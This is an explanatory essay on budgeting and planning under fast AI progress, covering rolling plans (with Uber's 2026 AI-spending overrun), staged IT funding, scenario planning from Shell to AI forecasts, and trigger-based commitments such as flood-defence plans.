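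Even if Burry is wrong about how long chips last, he could still be right that the accounts misstate profits. Suppose a chip works for six years and its rent falls about 26 percent a year, in line with the 1.35-fold annual improvement in what a dollar buys. The chip then earns 71 percent of its lifetime rent in the first three years, but depreciating it evenly over six years charges only half of its cost to those years. Profits look too high at first and too low later. The November fall in rents would widen this gap if it lasted, and Burry said on 30 November that if the reports were true, the decline had only begun.

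Lenders have to care about how long servers last more than shareholders do, because a bond that falls due in ten years will, by anyone's estimate, outlive the servers it paid for. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's arrangements with Google and Amazon are circular. Google sells it computing, owns shares in it, bought about $10 billion more of them under a March agreement and may provide up to another $20 billion. Amazon has a similar arrangement, and releases its money in steps as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing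 capacity.

Moerdler sees little immediate danger for the largest cloud companies, which have other customers and other income. He worries more about specialist suppliers that borrow at high rates and need a steady stream of renters, because they will be the first in trouble when computing stops being scarce.

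## Rolling plans: company budgets and IT projects

Anthropic owes its suppliers money into the 2030s, while most of its business customers pay by use and can cut back next month. A customer that reviews its AI spending only once a year gets little benefit from that flexibility. With a rolling plan, the finance department still plans a year or more ahead, but it revises the plan every month or quarter and commits money only until the next revision.

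### Plan, bind, observe, replan

Managers plan a fixed number of periods, N (the planning horizon), but commit only to the first (the commitment horizon). When that period ends, they compare the results with what they expected and plan the next N periods afresh. Factories have scheduled production this way for decades, and chemical engineers control refineries the same way.

Suppose the help-desk company also pays by use for an AI tool for its programmers. In December 2026 its managers plan the five quarters from January 2027 to March 2028 at $60,000 each, and commit only the first $60,000. By the end of March the tool has cost $75,000. The managers now plan from April 2027 to June 2028, starting from the higher figure, and must either find another $15,000 a quarter or move the simpler work to a cheaper model. With an annual budget of $240,000 and a review every October, they would discover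 the higher spending with only $15,000 left for the last three months of the year.

The plan has to reach at least one lead time plus one review interval ahead. The company's help-desk software took eleven months from decision to use. Managers who meet quarterly must therefore decide at each meeting on any such system they will need within fourteen months, because the next meeting would be too late. The shortest workable plan is about five quarters.

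How often to review depends on how fast a plan goes stale and how much work it takes to replace. Suppose each review costs c in managers' time, and a plan loses an extra k per month for every month of its age. With a review every R months, the average monthly cost is

c/R + kR/2,

which is lowest when R = √(2c/k). If a review takes $20,000 of managers' time and k is $10,000, they should meet every two months. If k is $2,500, every four months is enough. Because of the square root, a plan that goes stale twice as fast needs a review only about 1.4 times as often. AI ability now doubles in roughly half the time it took on METR's long-run trend, and on this formula that is a reason to shorten a three-month interval to about two.

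Frequent revision also causes instability, which manufacturers call nervousness. Forecasts contain noise, so a plan that follows every forecast swings back and forth. Managers who hire a tester in March because usage jumped and let the tester go in June because it fell pay for both changes and end up with the same staff. The usual remedy is a frozen period, a near-term part of the plan that nobody may change. It can be longer than one review interval. In *Freezing the Master Production Schedule under Rolling Planning Horizons*, Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987) simulated factory schedules and found that planners could freeze up to about half of the horizon at little extra cost.

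Rolling plans also weaken accountability. A manager who overspends in March and gets a higher figure for the spring has no fixed number to answer for in December. Keeping the original plan on file solves most of this, if someone compares it with the current one. Suppliers are harder to manage, because they charge more for short contracts or refuse them, and a builder or chip maker with a long lead time will not wait for a customer's next quarterly meeting.

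### Uber's 2026 budget

Uber set its 2026 AI budget during 2025. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that this was before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Uber then encouraged its engineers to use the tools as much as possible and ranked the engineers on internal leaderboards. In the spring, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the budget he thought he would need was "blown away already".

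Accounts differ on how long the money lasted. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) describes a budget for AI coding tools. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the money ran out in the first quarter and calls it the IT budget, which is probably loose wording, since an IT budget covers much more than AI.

A simple model gives an idea of the growth involved. Suppose the budget assumed the same spending every month, so that the year's money is 12 units of one planned month each. Suppose also that January went to plan and that spending then multiplied by g each month. For the money to last exactly four months,

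1 + g + g² + g³ = 12,

which gives g ≈ 1.81, or growth of 81 percent a month.

| End of | Spent that month, in planned months | Share of the year's budget spent | Share the plan allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.0 | 8% | 8% |
| February | 1.8 | 23% | 17% |
| March | 3.3 | 51% | 25% |
| April | 5.9 | 100% | 33% |

Uber's January spending showed no sign of an overrun. Managers who checked monthly would have seen in February that spending was 81 percent above plan that month, while those who checked quarterly would first have noticed after half the budget was gone. If Uber had held spending at February's level for the rest of the year, it would have finished 74 percent over budget. At March's level it would have spent three times the budget, and at April's level five times.

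Uber surely planned for some growth in spending, so if January was on plan, spending actually grew faster than 81 percent a month. If the money ran out in three months, the same model gives 185 percent a month.

Some of the surge may have come from a change in pricing rather than from engineers using more. Angelo notes that Anthropic had switched from a flat fee to charging by the token, the small unit of text that AI companies use to measure usage. The Information reported that many other firms were struggling with the same change. An annual budget based on the old price would have been wrong even if engineers had written no additional code.

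### What the cap did, and what lowered the bill

By early June, Uber had given every employee a separate limit of $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison calculated that an engineer who reached the limit on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, about 11 percent of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States.

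The cap commits money one month at a time, and Uber can change it the next month. But it limits only what each person spends, so the total still depends on how many people use the tools. A thousand employees who reach the limit on one tool cost $1.5 million a month, and seven thousand cost $10.5 million. The number of weekly users at Uber grew sevenfold between February and August.

In late August Uber published its own account of how it had controlled the total. The company broke its AI spending into six terms that multiply together:

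people using the tools × sessions each person starts × exchanges in a session × calls to a model in an exchange × tokens in a call × price of one token.

Uber wanted the first two to keep growing, so it worked on the others. Software now sends smaller tasks to cheaper models. Uber caps an interactive session at 400,000 tokens, even on models that can handle a million. Engineers see the running cost of a session as they work. The system used to keep processed text for five minutes, after which it had to process the text again at full price. Uber found that engineers often left sessions idle for longer than that, so it extended the period to an hour.

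With one model held fixed, the cost per 1,000 requests fell almost 34 percent from its peak, and the cost per session fell 52 percent from its June peak. Weekly requests grew 9.4-fold over the six months to August, but Uber described total spending as relatively stable since April. QCon San Francisco's *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026), the summary of a November talk by the same engineer, puts the start of this stability in May.

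The 34 percent cut in unit costs cannot by itself explain why spending stabilized, because it offsets only a 1.5-fold rise in requests. If requests grew steadily, they rose about 4.5-fold between April and August, and the average cost per request had to fall nearly 80 percent to keep spending flat. Either Uber moved a lot of work to cheaper models, or most of the growth came before April. Spending also stabilized at a high level, and in the simple model a year that levels off at April's rate still costs five times the original budget.

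Naga wrote in August that Uber had treated efficiency "as an engineering problem rather than a budget problem". Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, noted that Naga did not say whether the company was using more or less computing than before. Naga's description is fair but incomplete, because the engineers' savings came after the budget had failed.

Uber measures its costs far better than its benefits. In May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect heavier use of Claude Code to more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said. Managers who know only the cost can keep a rolling plan affordable, but they cannot tell whether to double or halve next quarter's budget.

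### Overruns are common, and Uber's is rare

Orosz (2026) drew on details from 15 technology companies in *AI token spending out of control*, published in April, and described spending on agents as having exploded at many such firms within two or three months. But Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), who talked to people at more than 50 companies for *TokenBudgeting*, thought the stories about Uber and Meta were overstated, and blamed poor incentives that they had not found elsewhere. At many companies, most employees never came close to their limits. The median customer of Ramp, a corporate card company, spent $136 per employee on AI, while customers at the 99th percentile spent almost $90,000 a year. For the median customer, even a tenfold overrun would cost about as much as a laptop for each employee.

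Huang and colleagues sell research to investors in AI companies and did some of their interviews at a conference for data and AI professionals, so their sample leans towards enthusiasts. Still, their account fits the idea that Uber created much of its own problem, because a leaderboard that rewards use will increase use however often a company reviews its plans.

The surveys contradict them less than first appears. In McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence*, from July 2026, 93 percent of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. That figure rests on only 75 people, according to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*. The consulting firm Capgemini surveyed 500 executives in November, and its *La plupart des entreprises prévoient d’adopter une stratégie d’IA multi-modèles* (2026) reported that nearly six in ten companies had AI costs significantly above forecast. But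 the companies that overspent did so by 24 percent on average, and about one organization in five went more than 30 percent over, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Rising AI costs push enterprises towards multi-model strategies* (2026). McKinsey and Capgemini both sell help with AI costs, but a 24 percent overrun seems too modest to be a sales exaggeration.

In the same flat-budget model, a 24 percent overrun means that spending grows about 3.8 percent a month and the money runs out around the start of November. If monthly bills normally vary by 10 percent either way, nobody would notice the growth in February, but it would become visible around June, when total spending is 10 percent over plan. Quarterly reviews are enough for such a company, and monthly ones would mostly make it react to normal variation. Uber needed monthly reviews, and a company cannot always know in advance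 whether it will too. A company can therefore check the bill every month but reopen the plan only if the bill is, say, 25 percent off.

That requires knowing what has been spent. Half of the executives Capgemini surveyed said their organizations often approve AI spending without knowing the full commitment. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organizations with at least $50 million in revenue and found that in about 11 percent of organizations, respondents did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025. McKinsey reports that an agent can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a task as on another, so even a careful forecast for a small team may be far off. Forecasting is easier for larger teams because some of the variation averages out.

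### Gartner's 90-day rule

Next year's budgets leave less room for such surprises. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026), based on its latest survey of technology executives, projects that IT budgets will grow by 3.7 percent on average in 2027 and funding for AI agents by 31.8 percent. The growth left for other IT spending depends on how much of the budget agents already take. If they take 5 percent, the rest can grow by about 2.2 percent. If they take 10 percent, the rest can grow by 0.6 percent, which is a cut after inflation. At about 12 percent, the growth in agent funding uses up the entire increase.

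Gartner recommends requiring every AI investment to demonstrate business value within 90 days or be terminated. Under this kind of rolling plan, a project ends unless somebody makes the case for continuing it, whereas in most organizations a project keeps its funding unless somebody challenges it. The rule is meant to end what Gartner calls "zombie AI", projects that keep consuming resources without delivering anything. It seems sensible for a subscription that a team can start using immediately.

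A 90-day deadline is too blunt for projects with longer lead times. It would have ended the help-desk company's eleven-month project in the first spring. Only 13 percent of Gartner's respondents reported significant value from AI tools so far, so a company that enforced the deadline strictly might have very few projects left, most of them small. Managers would also learn to choose measures that look good by day 90. It would be better to set the first deadline at the lead time plus a quarter, and until then check only whether the project is on schedule.

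### Why most firms kept the annual budget

Some management writers would go further and abolish the annual budget. The best-known case for this is Jeremy Hope and Robin Fraser's *Beyond Budgeting* (2003), which argues that an annual budget acts as a fixed contract. In their account, managers bargain for easy targets in the autumn, spend whatever is left in December so as not to lose it, and ignore opportunities the budget did not foresee. This description fits the Pentagon offices that rush to use up their operating money each summer, though not the overspending by Uber's engineers.

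Their examples were companies that had managed without a budget. Svenska Handelsbanken, a Swedish bank, gave up budgets in the 1970s and judged its branches by comparing them with each other. Borealis, a Danish plastics maker, stopped budgeting in the 1990s and split the budget's work among separate tools. Rolling forecasts looked five quarters ahead, while a separate set of measures provided the targets. This split addresses the accountability problem, because managers have less reason to shade a forecast if nobody's bonus depends on it, and the target stays fixed when the forecast changes.

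Hope and Fraser chose companies that had succeeded, so their cases cannot show how often the change works. Handelsbanken could also compare hundreds of similar branches, which a company with one factory cannot do.

Surveys of ordinary firms found that few wanted to abolish the budget. Ekholm and Wallin (2000), in *Is the annual budget really dead?*, received answers from 168 large Finnish companies. About a quarter were keeping the traditional budget as it was, roughly 60 percent were improving it, and only about one in seven had dropped it or was considering doing so. Many ran rolling forecasts alongside the budget. Libby and Lindsay (2010), in *Beyond budgeting or budgeting reconsidered?*, surveyed medium-sized and large firms in Canada and the United States. Around four in five used budgets to control their managers, and nearly all of those planned to continue.

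Libby and Lindsay also found that budgets in practice were more flexible than the critics had described. Firms revised them, and superiors used judgment when a manager missed a target for reasons beyond the manager's control. If that is right, the choice between a fixed budget and a rolling plan is less stark than it looks on paper. Firms mostly kept a yearly figure to hold people to account and added a rolling forecast. Neither survey covered spending that can double in a month, because in 2010 few companies had any.

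### Thorough plans in turbulent conditions

IT departments plan projects as well as running costs, and for projects there is some evidence against planning little and often. *Information systems planning in a turbulent environment* (Salmela, Lederer and Reponen, 2000) compared a formal, comprehensive planning effort with an informal, incremental one in which managers dealt with issues as they came up. The comprehensive effort was more successful.

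Two cases prove little, but the result has a plausible explanation. A company that studies all its systems together learns which ones depend on each other, and that knowledge lasts longer than any list of projects. Managers who decide one issue at a time may never learn about these dependencies. Newkirk and Lederer (2006) surveyed 161 information-systems executives about planning under uncertainty and also found little support for the view that uncertainty makes thorough planning pointless. In *Strategic information systems planning* (2003), they and Srinivasan had found signs of a limit to how much planning helps, since a moderate amount went with the best results. The executives rated the success of their own planning, which favors those who had put effort into it.

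Rolling plans can still be thorough, because how often managers plan is separate from how much they examine when they do. A department can map its systems properly once and then revisit the order of projects every quarter. If it reviews every month but never maps its systems, it is cutting the wrong work.

### Extreme overruns and staged funding

IT projects also need reviews because a minority of them run far over budget, a risk that has little to do with how fast technology improves. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent. One project in six overran by 200 percent on average, which implies that the other five in six came in slightly under budget on average.

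*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) followed this up with 5,392 projects and found that overruns follow a power law. The chance of an overrun larger than x is proportional to x^(−a) for some constant a, so each doubling of x cuts the probability by the same factor. If a were 1.5, for example, and one project in ten overran by more than 100 percent, about 3.5 percent would overrun by more than 200 percent and 1.25 percent by more than 400 percent. A bell curve centered on zero with the same one-in-ten chance would put the odds of an overrun above 400 percent at about one in seven million. A manager who expects the bell curve will treat such an overrun as a freak event and keep funding the project in the belief that the worst is over.

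They traced the extreme cases to dependence between components. In their simulations, a fault in one component spread to others that relied on it, and the costs cascaded.

Staged funding limits the damage from cost overruns. The sponsor approves money for one part of a project and reviews the result before deciding on the next. Suppose a $40 million project has a one-in-six chance of ending up at three times its budget, $120 million. A sponsor who recognizes such a project after a first stage of $10 million, and stops, avoids spending $110 million but has to do without the system. Averaged over all projects, the saving is about $18 million each, or nearly half the budget. Even a sponsor who recognizes only half of the bad projects saves about $9 million on average, which would cover the cost of many reviews. The difficulty is that someone must be willing to stop the project, and the first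 stage must produce something concrete enough to judge.

In 2005 the FBI abandoned a case-management system called Virtual Case File after spending about $170 million. It bought the replacement, Sentinel, in four phases. By the summer of 2010, according to the Justice Department's inspector general, it had spent about $405 million of a $451 million budget and had received only two of the four phases. The FBI then stopped its main contractor's work and took over development itself, with a smaller team that delivered working pieces every few weeks. Sentinel went into use in July 2012, about two and a half years later than planned. Buying in phases did not prevent the overspending, but it made it obvious how little the money had bought and gave the bureau a point at which it could stop.

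Making staging a general rule has proved harder. In the early 2010s the White House budget office told agencies to deliver working parts of major IT projects every six months. When GAO checked 89 projects at five agencies in 2014, almost three-quarters had no plans to deliver that often. The Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017, has more leverage because it releases money in installments as agencies reach agreed milestones, and it generally expects them to repay some of it. GAO reported in December 2023 that the projects had so far achieved minimal savings, which is disappointing for a fund meant partly to save money. But stage reviews check whether a project delivers what it promised, and many of these projects were meant to improve security, where success does not produce savings.

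The British government learned to build IT projects in stages after an expensive failure. The National Programme for IT, which began in 2002, was to give the English health service electronic patient records under ten-year contracts with a few large suppliers. In 2011 the government announced that it was dismantling the program. The Government Digital Service, which was then forming, established a sequence that most new public services still follow. A small team studies the problem, tries out solutions, and then runs a trial version with real users. Assessors can hold the service back between phases.

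Universal Credit, which merged six working-age benefits into one payment, began under the older approach to planning. By April 2013 the Department for Work and Pensions had spent £425 million, and the National Audit Office reported that the department had written off £34 million of new software. The government reset the program, and the Treasury approved money a year at a time while the full business case was still pending. A small in-house team built a new version and tried it in one part of south London before extending it. In the last two weeks of March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, almost a million people made new claims, and the system handled them.

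Ministers had promised to finish the move to Universal Credit in 2017, but the Department for Work and Pensions was still transferring people from the old benefits in 2025. Some of the delay came from policy changes and some from deliberate caution, since a mistake would have left families without money for rent. Because approvals were yearly and the completion date kept moving, Parliament had little except the original promise to measure the delay against.

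## Scenario planning

A rolling plan lets managers correct a decision once the results come in, but a seven-year contract or a new data center has to be roughly right from the start. In scenario planning, managers test such decisions in advance by working out how each would turn out in several possible futures.

Planners begin with the uncertainties that could change the decision and ignore the rest. They combine the most important ones into a few futures, usually two to four, and check that each is internally consistent. For example, a future in which AI agents do most office work but companies buy no more computing would need an explanation. They then test every option in every future and keep the ones that do acceptably in all of them. They also list the early signs of each future, so that managers can tell which one is arriving while they still have time to act.

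### Shell and the oil crisis

Government agencies in France and the United States used scenarios in the 1950s, but the oil company Shell made the method famous. The economist Pierre Wack led the work there from 1971 to 1981 and described it in *Scenarios* (1985). Until then Shell had planned six years ahead from a single forecast. Six years was too short for an industry with such long lead times, and an internal study of the year 2000 suggested that steady growth could not last. An early attempt at Shell's French company combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting scenarios did not help managers, who already knew about both uncertainties.

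Wack made progress by looking for events that had already happened but whose effects had not yet arrived. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges brings high water to Benares about a week later. Shell's planners looked for similar certainties in oil by studying the exporting countries one at a time. None had both plenty of oil and a use for much more money. Saudi Arabia would gain by leaving oil in the ground, so it was not going to pump the 20 million barrels a day that the oil companies' reasoning required by 1985. A sharp price rise was therefore nearly certain, and only its date and size were uncertain.

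In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top management several scenarios with an oil shortage in 1975. They added others in which supply stayed sufficient, to show how much luck that would take. One of these required three extremely unlikely developments, including big discoveries in every promising region at once. The shortage came in the autumn of 1973.

Accounts of what Shell did with the warning differ. Shell (2013) says that its decision makers were mentally prepared for the worst. Wack wrote that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were really acting on the scenarios in the months after they saw them. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, say that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group of planners in London had written them without involving enough senior managers. Wack's version is probably the most reliable,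 since he had the most to gain from a more flattering one. Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, credits the scenarios with Shell's quick recovery and mentions a gas plant in Brunei that opened in 1972, but Shell must have started building that plant well before September 1972.

The planners' 1973 set included two "phantom" futures in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late. They used these to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Measuring regret can help planners choose between options when nobody knows how likely each future is.

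### Three contracts in three futures

Suppose a government agency wants AI to read the forms that citizens send in, and has three offers covering the next three years. A fixed contract costs $8 million a year. Yearly contracts cost $10 million in the first year and the market price after that, plus $1 million each year for a new tender and moving the work. A contract with an exit option costs $9 million a year, but the agency can leave after the first year for a $2 million fee and switch to yearly contracts.

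The agency's planners think the market price depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, the service will still cost $10 million a year in the second and third years. If it is steady, the price will fall to $6 million in the second year and $4 million in the third. If it is very fast, the price will fall to $2 million and then $1 million. The table gives the total cost in millions of dollars, with the regret in parentheses. Regret is the extra cost compared with the cheapest contract in the same future.

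| Contract | Slow progress | Steady progress | Very fast progress | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for three years | 24 (0) | 24 (2) | 24 (9) | 9 |
| Yearly | 32 (8) | 22 (0) | 15 (0) | 8 |
| Three years with an exit | 27 (3) | 23 (1) | 16 (1) | 3 |

The contract with an exit has the smallest worst-case regret, although it is not the cheapest in any of the three futures. The agency also needs a signal for when to leave. If the market price at the end of the first year is below $7 million, leaving is cheaper even if the price never falls again.

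This rule, called minimax regret, doesn't require probabilities, so it is useful when planners have no estimates of them. If they do have estimates, the rule ignores them. Yearly contracts beat the exit contract by $1 million in two of the futures and lose by $5 million if progress is slow, so an agency that puts the chance of slow progress below one in six would do better on average with yearly contracts. The result also depends on which futures the planners included, since yearly contracts would have had no regret if they had left out slow progress.

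### Two methods from RAND

Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the Army, which was trying to plan 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the method in five steps. Planners start with an existing plan, list the assumptions it rests on, and pick out those that are both important and likely to fail. For each of these, they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption weakening. They also choose shaping actions to help the assumption hold and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

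The agency's fixed contract rests on the assumption that the service will not get much cheaper. A rival's quote below $6 million would be a signpost that this assumption is failing. The agency cannot stop prices from falling, so it has no shaping action for this assumption, but it can hedge with a clause that makes the supplier match market prices, or by keeping its records in a format that other suppliers can read. The agency also assumes that the software will read the forms accurately. Giving the supplier a batch of old forms to test the software on before the contract starts would be a shaping action.

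Ordinary scenario planning can produce futures that are interesting but irrelevant to any decision. Assumption-based planning avoids this by considering only futures in which the plan fails. It works less well for an organization that has no plan yet, and it cannot help when everyone dismisses the possibility that an assumption is wrong. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a group of US officers who in 1940 rejected the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii. Recognizing a weak assumption also helps only if the organization acts in time. In late 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed an endless boom, and the market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn.

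Robust decision making, also from RAND, tests each option in thousands of simulated futures. Analysts build a model that calculates how each option turns out, run it with many combinations of inputs, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the option and run the model again. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using the method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that would cut greenhouse gas emissions.

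The agency's problem is small enough to solve by hand. If the market prices in the second and third years add up to less than $9 million, the fixed contract costs over $3 million more than the best choice. If they add up to more than $15 million, the same is true of yearly contracts. The regret of the exit contract stays within $3 million as long as the agency makes the right choice about leaving, but it can choose wrongly. If the market price is $8 million in the second year, the agency will probably stay, and if the price then drops to $1 million, it will have paid $27 million for what yearly contracts would have provided for $21 million. With dozens of uncertain inputs, the agency would need a computer to find such boundaries, but the computer varies only what the model contains. If the analysts never considered that the supplier might go bankrupt, more runs will not reveal that risk.

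### What the experiments found

Thirty-eight percent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenarios by 1981, but researchers had hardly tested whether the method worked. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the many published success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint".

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports the best test of scenario planning with working professionals. In workshops for a state transport department, a port and a federal transport agency, executives and officials judged real investments, such as highways and rail lines, over the next 30 years. In the state and port workshops, the experts first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They then worked in groups, each with a single scenario,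 before comparing results across all the scenarios. Overall confidence hardly changed. In the port workshop, it averaged 0.811 before and 0.814 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is certainty, although about 70 percent of the individual judgments there changed.

At the federal agency, the experts also became more willing to keep their options open. The share of recommendations that favored committing to specific projects, the least flexible choice, fell from 65 to 50 percent. There was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The experts also weren't accountable for their recommendations.

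The same experiments give a reason to be wary of any single scenario, because a scenario can shift professional judgment whether or not it is likely to come true. Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of organization. After a morning with one scenario, the experts who changed their minds mostly moved towards investments that suited it and away from those that did not.

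*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) describes an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same problem is worded differently. Scenarios also improved decision quality, as rated by the students themselves, more than traditional planning tools did. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) describes a business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who had imagined several futures were more likely to switch, but the exercise helped less if their old strategy had served them well, as is often the case for established companies when a new technology arrives.

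### Shell in Russia, and Nokia

Vecchiato traced Shell's oil and gas project on the Russian island of Sakhalin from 1994 to 2016. Shell's scenarios missed nearly all the specific events, including Gazprom's monopoly on gas exports, the arrest of the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and the suspension of the project's environmental licenses. But they included futures in which gas overtook oil and in which President Putin's government took more control of the industry.

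Shell's managers asked the government for a written assurance before starting a $10 billion expansion in 2003. In December 2006, while the licenses were suspended, they agreed to give Gazprom control, and Shell's stake fell from 55 to 27.5 percent. Liquefied gas exports began in 2009. ExxonMobil, which had a similar project on the same island, argued with Gazprom for years and was still bargaining over its gas in late 2017.

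The comparison may give the scenarios too much credit, because any oil company with experience of the Middle East could have imagined a government that wanted its oil and gas back. The study also ends in 2016. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Shell announced that it would leave the project, and it lost its stake.

Vecchiato's companion study, *Strategic Planning and Organizational Flexibility in Turbulent Environments*, compares Shell with Nokia. From 2001 Nokia surveyed its industry carefully and correctly foresaw that phones would absorb cameras, music players and the internet. It bet on its own operating system, Symbian, whose share of the smartphone market fell from 52 percent in 2008 to about 33 percent in 2010 as Apple and Google took over. Samsung backed several systems and moved to Google's Android when Android pulled ahead. The study concludes that foresight helps as long as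 a company knows who its competitors and suppliers are, but can commit the company to a wrong prediction when they are unclear. But Nokia is a poor test of scenarios because it planned with technology roadmaps, which follow one expected path. Samsung behaved more like a company that had tested its options against several possible futures.

### AI scenarios after 2026

In October 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In the least dramatic, "AI Disappoints", AI is only a little better than the generative tools of 2023. In the most advanced, a company launches a system that seems to be artificial general intelligence. In early 2026, the OECD published four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues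 or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats a slowdown, steady progress and rapid acceleration as plausible by 2030.

Progress by 2026 has already ruled out the bottom of these ranges. METR's 27-hour task time horizon is far beyond a slight improvement on the tools of 2023. A stall beginning in early 2026 is also ruled out, because the best models have improved a good deal since then and will not lose those abilities by 2030. METR's figures do not put 2026 above the top of the ranges. Whether progress this year counts as steady or accelerating depends on the baseline. AI is now improving much faster than METR's long-run trend, but slightly slower than the rate METR estimated in January for models since 2024.

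Planners should update the slow scenario rather than delete it. AI progress could still slow from its present level, leaving organizations with models that can do a day of skilled work but are no longer getting cheaper. That is roughly the agency's slow scenario, and removing it would change the agency's choice from the exit contract to yearly contracts.

*AI 2027*, the most widely read AI scenario, instead tells a single story month by month, with two endings. It was published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027 and is superintelligent by the end of that year. By late 2025 the group had moved its forecasts several years later, and in the spring of 2026 it moved them earlier again. If the time horizon METR measures keeps growing at its current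 pace, it would rise from 27 hours to about 60 by the end of March 2027. That is a week and a half of work, well short of what the story's AI programmers can do, so the story's dates are probably too early. The scenario would make a good fourth column in the agency's table, but on its own it could sway readers in the same way that a single scenario swayed the transport experts.

Scenarios about AI also go out of date faster than most. Shell has usually rebuilt its global scenarios every three years, and at the current pace the task time horizon would double ten times in that period. Generative AI may make faster revision practical. The Finnish food company Fazer and the British arm of the insurer Unum have tried a quicker process that uses it, described in MIT Sloan Management Review.

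### Scenarios bind no one

Critics can fairly say that scenario planning does not require an organization to act. Writing scenarios commits no money, and few organizations connect them to the budget. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe managers at a US transport company who had lively discussions about electric trucks but hesitated to present their scenarios to top executives for fear the scenarios would sound like fiction. At a city water utility, most operating managers did not know what to do with the scenarios they received. When someone proposed a new exercise ten years later, hardly anyone wanted to take part.

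Budgeting also discourages the choices that scenario planning supports. Schoemaker and Phadnis note that flexible strategies can look worse than rigid ones on standard financial measures, so managers reject them. For example, the agency's contract with an exit is not the cheapest in any of the three futures. A finance department that asks for a single forecast will therefore never choose it, whichever forecast it gets.

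Some defenders say scenarios were never meant to bind anyone. Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world, and expected better decisions to follow. Shell could take this approach because, like Texaco and Elf in Grant's study, it kept a separate medium-term plan for its commitments. But an organization without such a plan needs something more binding. By Wack's own count, the first scenarios changed behavior in at most a third of Shell's decision centers.

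Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend connecting scenarios to decisions an organization already has to make. A company unsure about demand can build a factory in stages and assign people to watch for signs of how demand is changing. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military with everything except weapons, had 15 experts rate about a hundred outside signals every quarter. The ratings alerted the agency to slowing commercial use of radio tags for tracking goods, and it adjusted its logistics plans sooner. A chemical company they call Alchemy tested its Asian supply chain against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios were going ahead smoothly, while managers were suspending those that suited only one.

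Organizations can also write the signs into a contract or rule that obliges someone to act when they appear. The agency could negotiate a clause requiring its supplier to match any market price below $7 million or release the agency from the contract without a fee. The clause would protect the agency even if its managers at the time had never read the scenarios.

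## Trigger-based commitments: frontier safety frameworks

The agency's price-matching clause is a trigger-based commitment, and it works without anyone predicting when prices will fall. AI developers have made similar commitments about dangerous abilities. They cannot predict when a model will be able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, but they can decide in advance what they will do once one can.

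### What a trigger needs

A trigger needs a measure and a threshold. For the agency, these could be the average of three quotes from rival suppliers and $7 million. Someone has to collect the quotes on fixed dates, or the price could fall without anyone at the agency noticing. The clause has to state the action and name the person who judges whether the quotes are comparable. That person should not work for the supplier. The clause should also say what happens if the action is not ready when the trigger fires. For example, if the supplier needs six months to work out a new price, the agency might pay at the $7 million rate in the meantime.

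Flood planners used triggers before AI companies did. Thames Estuary 2100, which the British government approved in 2012, is a plan to protect London from tidal floods until the end of the century. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, so the planners laid out several sequences of works, from higher river walls to a new barrier. They also chose indicators to watch, including the sea level and the condition of the existing walls. After a ten-year review, the Environment Agency brought forward the raising of some walls by fifteen years, to 2050. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues published a general version of the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer be good enough, then map which other measures would still be available.

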